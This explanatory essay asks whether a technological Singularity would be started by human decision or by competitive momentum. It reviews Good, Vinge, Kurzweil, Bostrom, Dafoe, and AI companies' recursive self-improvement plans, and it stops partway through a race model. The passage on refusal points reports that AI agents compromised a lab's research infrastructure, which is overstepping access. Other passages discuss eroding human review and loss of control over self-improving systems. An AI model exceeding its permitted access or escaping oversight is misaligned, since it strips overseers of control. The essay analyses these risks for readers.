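# Would a technological Singularity be started by human decision or by technological momentum, and has it already begun?

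## What a Singularity is, and what it would mean for one to begin

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change faster than people can predict or control. Most accounts centre on artificial intelligence (AI). Once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each generation may speed up the development of the next. For decades the idea was discussed mainly by statisticians, science-fiction writers and a few philosophers. In 2025 and 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to say it was already happening.

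People disagree about what would cause a Singularity to start. On the decision view, it would start because people who could have refrained chose to start it. On the momentum view, competition and accumulated progress would bring it about whatever any single actor chose. People also disagree about whether its early stage is already under way. In both disputes, they often misunderstand each other because "decide", "begin" and "Singularity" each have several meanings here.

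### Good's argument

The reasoning behind most versions of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has four steps.

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
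3. The machine is therefore a better designer than any person. Since people designed it, it can design something better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each one after that.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

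Steps 1 to 3 yield one machine that is better than any its human designers could have made. They don't establish how much better it is, or how hard it will be to improve further. If machines become harder to improve as they get better, the second machine may be only slightly better than the first, and the third hardly better than the second. So step 4 needs a premise that Good did not state, which is that each improvement makes the designer good enough to manage the next one, however much harder it is.

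The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and perhaps the most promising one to resist. It could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent. Gains that kept halving like this would continue indefinitely but total only about 21 per cent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject on similar grounds Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In their models, an explosion may not happen if new ideas become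 harder to find, or if some scarce input holds up the rest of the research.

Chalmers had a partial answer to such doubts. The thesis only has to hold for one family of machines, over enough generations to matter. At a steady 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, so the thesis could fail at the fiftieth without affecting the conclusion. The argument also does not need "intelligence" to be a single measurable thing. Programming ability would do, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers. What else would rise with programming ability is a separate question, which Chalmers found far from trivial. An explosion in the capacity to do science seemed more plausible to him than one in the capacity to be happy.

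Chalmers's conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision by people, or by their machines, that a Singularity would be a bad thing and that the research should stop. This qualification matters a good deal for the first dispute, because the argument is about what sufficiently capable designers could bring about. It leaves open whether anyone would choose to stop them and whether that choice would work.

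### What the word has meant

Good did not use the word "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had used it in conversation in the 1950s, apparently about ordinary technological progress, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later applied it to the creation of minds greater than human ones. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge compared the change to the rise of humankind, with people standing to the new minds roughly as other animals stand to people. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had met the problem first, when their most careful extrapolations began to end in something they could not describe. Vinge considered four routes to such minds: computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of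 the human brain. Vinge estimated that the Singularity would probably come between 2005 and 2030.

Vinge's Singularity is thus a limit on human foresight and does not require anything to become infinite. In the narrower mathematical sense, a quantity has a singularity when it grows towards infinity as a particular date approaches.

In a well-known example from 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite in late 2026. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The day passed without incident. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population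 and CO2 Emissions* (2025) shows that population did follow a curve of this kind from about 1700 to 2000, heading for infinity in about 2030. The pattern then broke, so even three centuries of good fit did not mean that the curve would continue to its endpoint.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone who models AI progress expects a literal infinity. When an equation reaches infinity at some date, Ord takes this as a sign that something left out of the equation must take over before then. The equation may still describe a long and very steep climb up to that point. The absence of a mathematical singularity is therefore weak evidence against a Singularity in Vinge's sense, because progress could stay finite, and even look quite regular on a graph, and still be too fast for anyone to foresee or steer.

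A third term, recursive self-improvement, describes a process: AI contributes to the making of better AI, which contributes more in turn. Ord applies it very broadly. It covers cases where people still do almost all of the work, cases where AI multiplies the speed of progress by some fixed amount, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Other writers apply it only once AI has taken over the whole job of improving itself. In the broad use, recursive self-improvement need not explode. An intelligence explosion is the more dramatic possibility, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances fit into months or less. (Usage varies here too: Cunningham and colleagues keep "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time.)

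### The research loop and the organisations around it

AI would have to speed up AI research and development (AI R&D), the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Much of this work depends on compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run their systems. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute they need to reach a given level of capability, and it rises when someone finds a better method. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

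The same economists trace what they call the core feedback loop through these quantities. Better algorithms, together with compute, produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Good's argument is about this loop, and the missing premise is about how strongly it feeds back. The loop runs inside a wider economy, in which people build chip factories and power stations on their own schedule.

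A handful of organisations come up constantly in both disputes:

- OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Anthropic, also American, makes the Claude models.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
- METR is an independent evaluator, best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.
- Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on compute, algorithms and capabilities.

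### What would count as a decision

An intelligence explosion would count as started by human decision if the people who started it knew what they were starting, could have refrained, and would have changed the outcome by refraining. The third condition is the most difficult, as an invented case shows.

Suppose five companies, A to E, are each building a system that can carry out AI R&D without human help, and that any such system will set off an intelligence explosion once it is running. A expects to finish in January, B in March, C in April, D in June and E in September. The head of each company understands this, is under no threat, and can cancel the project with a signature. If only the head of A cancels, the explosion starts in March, when B finishes. If only one of the others cancels, it still starts in January. Each head decides freely and with full knowledge, but none of them can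 prevent the explosion by cancelling alone.

If all five companies cancel together, the explosion does not happen, at least until a sixth company appears. No company can decide the matter alone, but the group can if its members are able to make an agreement, check on each other and keep newcomers out. Small changes to the story also alter the answer. If A is ten years ahead of the rest, A alone decides whether an explosion happens in that decade. If the five heads believe their systems are ordinary products, the first condition fails and nobody has decided to start an explosion. Vinge thought such ignorance quite likely, and imagined researchers protesting afterwards that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

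Whether A's choice made a difference also depends on what counts as the outcome. If A cancels, a different company causes the explosion two months later, possibly with better or worse precautions. A's choice made no difference to someone who cares only whether the explosion happens, but it made a great deal of difference to someone who cares when it happens or who causes it. Vinge believed that a Singularity could not be prevented, but he still wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared the start to an avalanche. People might be unable to prevent a Singularity but still have some power over its initial conditions.

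Good took different sides on this question at different times. The 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, then discusses what such a machine would be worth and how much money anyone would put up for it. It reads as an argument for funding the project. In 1998, in a biographical note written for an award ceremony but never read out there, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The note, reproduced in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes the builders as lemmings and says that international competition is why people "cannot prevent the machines from taking over".

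### What would count as a beginning

"It has begun" can mean at least three things, which ask for very different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a Singularity has begun once AI contributes to making better AI. By this standard, it began years ago. Ord's examples include AI that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016, AI that discovered a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and AI that by 2026 was helping to write the code for new AI systems. Hardly anyone disputes such cases. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could be said to contribute to its own improvement. If "begun" means only this, we can infer little from it about what comes next.

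A stronger claim is that AI measurably speeds up AI progress. Showing this requires comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace the same developers would have reached without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. Accelerating progress is not enough to support the claim, because companies have also been hiring researchers and buying compute, and either could explain the acceleration.

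The strongest claim is that the acceleration has become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Suppose each generation of AI improves on the last by the same proportion and takes twelve months to build. If AI tools cut that interval to eight months and it stays there, AI has sped up progress, but the new pace is constant. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if the interval keeps shrinking, to six months and then to four and a half, while the company building the AI hires nobody and installs no new chips.

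A person can consistently accept the first claim and deny the third, and Cunningham and colleagues do roughly that. They see signs of a feedback loop, but estimate that it would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability raised the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent, though they think it has been increasing. They add that a self-sustaining acceleration might not last long, since a shortage of people, compute or data could still stop it. So even the third sense falls short of a Singularity as Vinge meant it, which would require progress to keep accelerating until humans could no longer predict or control it.

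Both disputes depend on what counts as the beginning. If a Singularity began when AI first helped to improve AI, people started it years ago in many small steps, and most of them could not have known what they were starting. If it begins only when the acceleration sustains itself, and that has not happened yet, someone may still be able to decide whether to start it.

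## The case that a Singularity would be started on purpose

Around 2000 a small group who called themselves singularitarians began trying to bring about a Singularity on purpose. The word dates from 1991, when the futurist Mark Plus used it for anyone who believed in the concept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher then about twenty, gave it a narrower meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). A singularitarian in this sense thinks that a Singularity is possible, that it is not mystical, that it would benefit the world, and that people should work to make it happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used the word more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they work to bring it about.

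In texts from 2000 and 2001, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program designed from the outset to understand its own workings and rewrite them. It could be worse than people at many things, as long as it programmed well enough to improve itself once. The improved version would then look for the next improvement. Good's argument began with a machine that already surpassed every human designer, whereas a seed AI would start out much weaker. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to pursue the project. Had the project succeeded, a few programmers would have started the Singularity deliberately, writing the seed, knowing what it was for and choosing when to run it.

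Within eight months, Yudkowsky began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from how to build powerful AI to how to build "friendly AI". In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs, and in 2025 he published a book with Nate Soares called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had reversed his position on whether to build such a machine but still held that it would exist only if somebody built it, so he addressed both his early appeals and his later warnings to the people who might do so.

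### What companies say they intend

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the company until September 2026 to build an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and until March 2028 to build a stronger AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this standard and assessed its own system against it. It reported strong progress towards the second goal and kept the March 2028 deadline.

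On the same day, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Pachocki thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but it gives priority to self-improvement and to automated research on alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards). Yet Pachocki does not think it is right for researchers collectively to greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term, and asks everyone to make "a conscious choice on how to proceed".

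OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision, but says this does not commit it to rapid recursive self-improvement. OpenAI therefore foresees an intelligence explosion as a possible result of its plan but has not endorsed one. The decision view requires only that OpenAI knowingly take this risk, just as someone who lights a campfire in a dry forest, knowing it may spread, decides to risk a forest fire without intending to start one.

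Anthropic's public position contains less of a plan. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, describes a company handing more and more of its development work to its own models. It says that this trend, taken far enough, leads to a system that can design and build its own successor. Anthropic calls this outcome "not inevitable", and says that what happens next depends on whether the trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does. Much of this reads like a forecast, but Anthropic is one of the few companies producing the trend and could contribute less to it.

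Google DeepMind's intentions are less clear. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, but that leaves open whether anyone chose to start one. Google's actions are slightly better evidence. In 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, and Google supplied backing and computing power. Dean's announcement, reproduced in Jacobs' *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop*, gives the company's mission as automating "machine learning, science, and engineering". Axios reported that Discovery Loop would first use its research system to improve its own AI designs.

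The nearest thing to a well-funded seed AI project is Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up with offices in London and San Francisco. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, said in January in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that "AI is code, and AI can code." He hoped that closing this loop correctly would automate the scientific method. The company came out of secrecy in May with $650 million and a team of fewer than 30, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). It said recursively self-improving AI would be the fastest path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

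Recursive's founders could hardly plead ignorance afterwards, as the researchers in Vinge's scenario do. One of them, Jeff Clune, calls the risks "tremendous" in his essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, and writes that he has thought about them for over a decade and lost sleep over them on many nights.

### Kaplan's "ultimate risk"

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves. Landymore, in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment*, quotes him as calling this perhaps "the biggest decision or scariest thing to do".

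AI already trains AI in a limited way. In distillation, developers use a large model to train a smaller one, which comes close to matching the large model's performance. Kaplan was worried about systems that make large advances with no people involved, because people might then lose control of the systems or no longer know what the systems were doing. Before allowing such advances, Kaplan would want to know whether the systems are helpful and harmless, whether they understand people, and whether they would let people keep control over their own lives.

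Kaplan speaks of a decision for humanity, but humanity has no procedure for making one. If a company had an AI system that could train itself, its management would decide whether to run it, unless a government stepped in. The interview is therefore better evidence that there will be a choice than that the public will have any part in it. Landymore also distrusts warnings of doom from AI companies, because they advertise how powerful the companies' products are. That is a fair reason to discount the dates, but a weaker reason to doubt that somebody would have to let the systems train themselves, which would be true whatever Kaplan's motives were. Kaplan also conceded that AI might stop improving, in which case nobody would face the decision.

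### Where someone can say no

The amount of computing power that AI now needs also supports the decision view. A seed AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind might have started on a few computers in a small office, and nobody outside could have objected. Modern AI needs far more computing power. Pachocki attributes most progress to increases in it, and treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Even Recursive, with its tiny staff, needed a multi-year agreement worth $410 million to run its research system on Amazon's computers (Amazon, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, 2026). Few organisations can pay for computing on this scale, and in each of them particular people sign the contracts and approve the work.

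In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an intelligence explosion as a very rapid "series of decisions to train and deploy increasingly capable AI systems". Pachocki, Clune and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark are co-authors, so people who make some of these decisions endorse this description.

One turn of the loop, from one model to its successor, passes through at least seven points at which somebody can refuse.

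1. Someone supplies the compute. An executive signs for it, investors pay, and often a cloud company such as Amazon has to agree to provide it. Refusing here is effective but slow, because contracts run for years.

2. Someone chooses what to work on. OpenAI sorts its agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI R&D into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In August 2026 high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced. People set the priorities, and they could have put mathematics ahead of self-improvement.

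3. Someone allows AI agents to run experiments. The agents need access to the company's computers, and the company can take it away. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then restored the service with many more restrictions.

4. Someone accepts the agents' work. New code and new methods have to go into the main codebase and the next training run. Anthropic found that its models produced code faster than people could review it, and it now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes as well. People can still reject a change, but they are less likely to have studied it closely.

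5. Someone starts the training run and lets it continue. Chan and colleagues note that runs can take three months or more, which leaves time to stop one. After the July incidents, OpenAI spent two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy.

6. Someone puts the new model to work inside the company. This closes the loop, because the model can now help to build its successor. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test systems before this point. They find that the reporting rules now in force do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies.

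7. Someone releases the model to customers. A government has already intervened at this point. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But a company can use a model for research without selling it, so blocking a release need not stop the loop.

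People have said no at several of these points, and in some cases work did stop, though it may not have stayed stopped. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models had already been using almost three times as much, and their allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI had heard from colleagues that researchers were finding other uses for the chips.

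A refusal would therefore have to be broad to stop an intelligence explosion, because if only one model is restricted, its chips can be used to train another. Controlling the supply of compute, or what all of it is used for, has a broader effect, but fewer people have that control.

### Many small approvals

A series of approvals could lead to an intelligence explosion that nobody approved. Anthropic's account of its own history shows how this might happen. Between 2021 and 2023, its staff wrote their own code. They later began pasting in short pieces written by chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now let agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Each change saved time and was easy to justify. An engineer who lets an agent run one more kind of test is making a decision about that test, and may never have thought about a Singularity.

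The approvals might also come too fast for anyone to consider them properly. In an illustrative calculation, Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research and that the efficiency of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If managers met to approve each doubling, they would have only about two weeks between the eighth and the ninth. Some improvements might not require approval of a new training run, since developers can keep improving an existing model.

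A defender of the decision view can reply that a goal connects the small approvals. OpenAI's managers may approve thousands of minor steps before March 2028, but they have announced what those steps are meant to achieve. Someone who decides to drive from Paris to Rome is still responsible for arriving there, even though the journey took many small turns of the wheel. This reply works less well for a company that has no target and hands each task over to AI as it becomes convenient.

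Some approvals also have much larger effects than others, so a few may deserve to be called the decision. Suppose that research tasks have to be done one after another and that any task given to AI takes no time. When AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 60 per cent it goes two and a half times as fast, at 90 per cent ten times, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore adds far more speed than going from 50 to 60. In reality, experiments and training runs take time and compute, so the speeds would be much lower. But the calculation shows why people who still do a small part of the work can limit the pace of all of it. Removing them is the step Kaplan called the scariest, and a company could require a formal decision before taking it.

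Human review could also end without anyone deciding to end it, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is in effect no longer reviewing. Even reviewers who pay close attention may not know which approval will be the critical one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely enough to measure. The people approving these steps would then be knowingly risking an explosion, which is less deliberate than knowingly starting one but much more deliberate than being carried along by the technology.

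### Choosing while rivals go ahead

If the head of a company believes that others will build self-improving AI anyway, going ahead may not be a free choice. Pachocki's phrase "the only way" suggests that OpenAI sees no real alternative. Anthropic writes that, without a way to coordinate globally, companies and governments will have to make difficult decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure. Anthropic was also under financial pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public as it issued these warnings. In February 2026 it had dropped a pledge not to train models without assured safeguards.

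But Pachocki wrote that self-improvement was the only way *to remain at the frontier*, and a company can give up its place there. It would lose money, staff and influence, and its leaders may believe that the world would be worse off with someone else in front. These may be good reasons for going ahead, but we don't usually conclude that people who act on such reasons had no choice. Pachocki also says that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, which it could not promise if competition left it no choice.

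The newer companies make the excuse of competitive pressure harder to accept. Recursive and Discovery Loop had no lead to protect when they started. Socher, Dean and their colleagues were eminent researchers who could have done other things, but they chose to enter the race. Existing companies can also cite each new entrant and each published deadline as another reason to keep racing. So part of the pressure that supposedly excuses the choice to race comes from other people making the same choice. The next section covers models of AI races, which are attempts to estimate how strong that pressure is.

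The objection is stronger if it is about the effect of refusing. Anthropic says that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause and would mainly change who was in the lead. So a company, like company A in the invented case of five companies, is free to stop but may not prevent an intelligence explosion by stopping alone. Only a joint refusal would prevent one, and Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it.

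## The case that it would arrive without anyone deciding on it

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and lived in deadly fear of it, he thought, progress would continue. Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also doubted that building strict rules into the machines would work, because rules tight enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

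The word "can" allows one exception, which is that a Singularity may be impossible. Vinge accepted that machines might never think, or that the brain might be far more powerful than the computers of the day. In that case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would not be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

Vinge's argument also assumes that someone would get around a ban. If all governments were afraid of a superhuman machine, that would have to be either a government that cheated or a builder that governments failed to notice. Hiding is harder now that AI takes so much computing power, so cheating is the main worry. But it is not obvious why a frightened government would cheat, since Vinge himself denied that a superhuman machine would be anybody's tool, and a government that agreed with him would gain nothing by getting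 one first. The argument works better for the advances leading up to such a machine, because each of those benefits its owner. If nobody can tell which advance is the last safe one, the benefits of the earlier ones may be enough to lead people past it.

### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil bases his argument on the pace of technological change rather than on rivalry. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that this change is exponential and that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his two best-known predictions, that AI will match people at every kind of task by 2029 and that people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. Kurzweil calls the second event the Singularity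 and, according to the same work, treats the law of accelerating returns as proof that it is inevitable.

Kurzweil names a cause for the trend, so it is a little unfair to object that he has fitted a curve to the past without showing what causes it. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that technology "builds on itself". People designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 engineers were designing computers at workstations, which worked out many of the details.

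Technology that builds on itself can grow in different ways, though. Let A stand for the level of technology, and suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to A raised to some power k. Whenever k is above zero, better technology speeds up progress. If k is 1, A grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A approaches infinity at a definite date. If k is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Kurzweil's mechanism is compatible with all three. He has to infer the strength of the feedback from the historical curve, but the feedback may not stay that strong, just as world population stopped following its own curve after three centuries.

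The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes machine superintelligence seriously but puts little weight on such curves. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, he notes that history seems to show a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the last, but he does not base his argument on this pattern. Kurzweil's own forecasts show that a trend can continue while predictions based on it fail. His essay *Accelerating Intelligence* argued that his models had predicted the developments of the 1990s and so justified confidence in continued exponential growth. It also predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear and that glasses and contact lenses would project displays directly onto people's retinas. Chips kept improving, but people still used screens in 2009.

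Even a curve that held perfectly would not show that nobody was deciding. The number of marriages in a country changes so little from year to year that a statistician can predict it, yet each couple chooses to marry. The momentum view also has to explain why people who wanted to depart from the curve could not, which the other theories of momentum try to do.

### Inertia in large systems

The historian Thomas Hughes gave the term "technological momentum" its meaning. His book *Networks of Power* (1983) follows the spread of electricity in Western countries from 1880 to 1930, and *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) sets out its main arguments. By the time a large technology is in wide use, engineers have spent years learning its methods, manufacturers have built factories for its parts, and banks have lent money against its future earnings. All of them have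 reasons to continue and much to lose by changing course.

Hughes did not think this made the outcome inevitable. The electricity industry eventually adopted alternating current, but direct current might have won if engineers had solved a different set of problems. Cities with access to the same technology also built different systems. Chicago had a few large power stations and London had many small ones, partly because the two cities divided political authority differently. Hughes thought technology pushes people and limits their options, but they still choose among those options.

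Another of his findings may support the momentum view better than inertia does. When one part of the electrical system held back the rest, inventors everywhere worked on it, and several often solved the problem independently at about the same time. If AI research works like this, a researcher who declines to publish an idea may delay it by only a few months.

AI's chip factories, data centres, trained staff and multi-year computing contracts give it plenty of inertia in Hughes's sense. Inertia explains why development continues, but a Singularity requires it to accelerate, and that acceleration would have to come from the research loop. According to Hughes's theory, interrupting the loop would be expensive, and more so the longer people waited. *Momentum*, an essay on his work, argues that societies should think hard before their first large commitments, and says that regulation in Western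 countries has usually come afterwards.

### What research would eventually find

Bostrom (2009) proposed a much longer-term version of the momentum argument in *The Future of Humanity*. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease".

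The reasoning is that neglected technologies get easier to develop. If nobody funds a line of research for fifty years, scientists in other fields will still build better instruments and learn more of the background, until the neglected work takes only a tiny effort. Funding decisions can therefore change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually do. Work on AI gets easier too, as the 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 shows. At that rate, a ban on large training runs that kept the same size limit for seven years could end up allowing the capabilities it was meant to prevent.

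Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time. Or it might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. A permanent and successful ban on self-improving AI would be an exception of the second kind. People could continue other scientific work, but they would have to keep enforcing the ban as the forbidden work became easier.

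The conjecture also has no dates in it, so humanity could put off an intelligence explosion for a thousand years without refuting it. Bostrom pointed out that having a capability does not mean using it in any particular way, or at all. People might know how to start an intelligence explosion and leave the system switched off. The conjecture supports the claim that somebody will one day be able to start a Singularity, but not the much stronger claim that nobody will be able to prevent one.

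### Competition as the driving force

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that competition would make people use a capability once they had it. He developed this theory as an academic, in work published in 2015, and explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Historians who reject technological determinism often say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

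Dafoe thinks of this as selection at several levels. A small community can live however it likes for a while, but to last and spread it must compete with other communities for money and materials. It may eventually have to defend itself too. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. This pressure can work without an actual war or bankruptcy, because people foresee the danger and adjust. Dafoe compares this to testing a wing in a wind tunnel, which spares the engineers a crash. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion.

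Japan is Dafoe's main example. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without them for about two centuries. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised. Dafoe also returns to Hughes's example of British power stations. Small local plants arguably suited British ideas about local democracy. Hughes was right that the British could choose to keep them, but that choice lasted only until the pressure of war made the plants too expensive. Britain then built a national grid.

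Both examples suggest conditions for the theory to hold:

- The technology has to give its users a real advantage over those who do without it.
- The users have to be able to put pressure on everyone else. Japan held out for so long partly because it is an island.
- There has to be enough time for the pressure to work, which may mean decades or centuries.
- Nobody must be able to stop the users from profiting, whether by force or by agreement.

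Dafoe accepts that the pressure has weakened, because military competition has declined and culture has become much more global. He also thinks that if countries could coordinate worldwide, they could limit their use of a dangerous AI system to whatever was safe.

Many historians and sociologists of technology would object to the whole approach. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises the American senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an independent force acting on people, which is not how most specialists understand technological change. When these scholars study an invention closely, they find people with competing ideas making decisions. They also worry that talk of inevitability discourages the public from asking for anything different. Dafoe thinks the disagreement is largely about scale. A historian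 who spends years studying one workshop will see choices but can miss the larger causes behind trends across whole civilisations.

He suspects that people overstate the importance of early choices, and that most technologies won because they were better. But he may underrate the number of possible trends. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects examples of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprising directions, and concludes that more paths are viable than we tend to assume.

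A more serious difficulty for a Singularity is that selection explains how a technology spreads after somebody has it, but not why anyone builds it first. The Japanese were responding to steamships that already existed, but no company has yet been beaten by a rival with fully self-improving AI. The first company to build it would be responding to an expectation about its rivals, and that expectation could be wrong, or could come true only because everyone acted on it. Dafoe does have an argument about first inventions, which is that researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any PhD student could experiment, and somebody was bound to find what worked. This is persuasive about ideas, but less so about systems that only a few companies can afford to train.

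Dafoe's own career fits a modest reading of his theory. He left academic work to join DeepMind because he believes that in pivotal moments a lot depends on the ideas and character of the few people present.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the pressure from expected rivals. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

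Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If both took full precautions, the leader would win. But the second team could get ahead by taking fewer, and the leader would then have to take fewer too to stay in front. The following steps show how far precautions would fall.

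1. The leader has chosen safety s. To overtake it, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − d.
2. If it does so, it wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − d.
3. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s. The second team's expected payoff is then s(1 − e).
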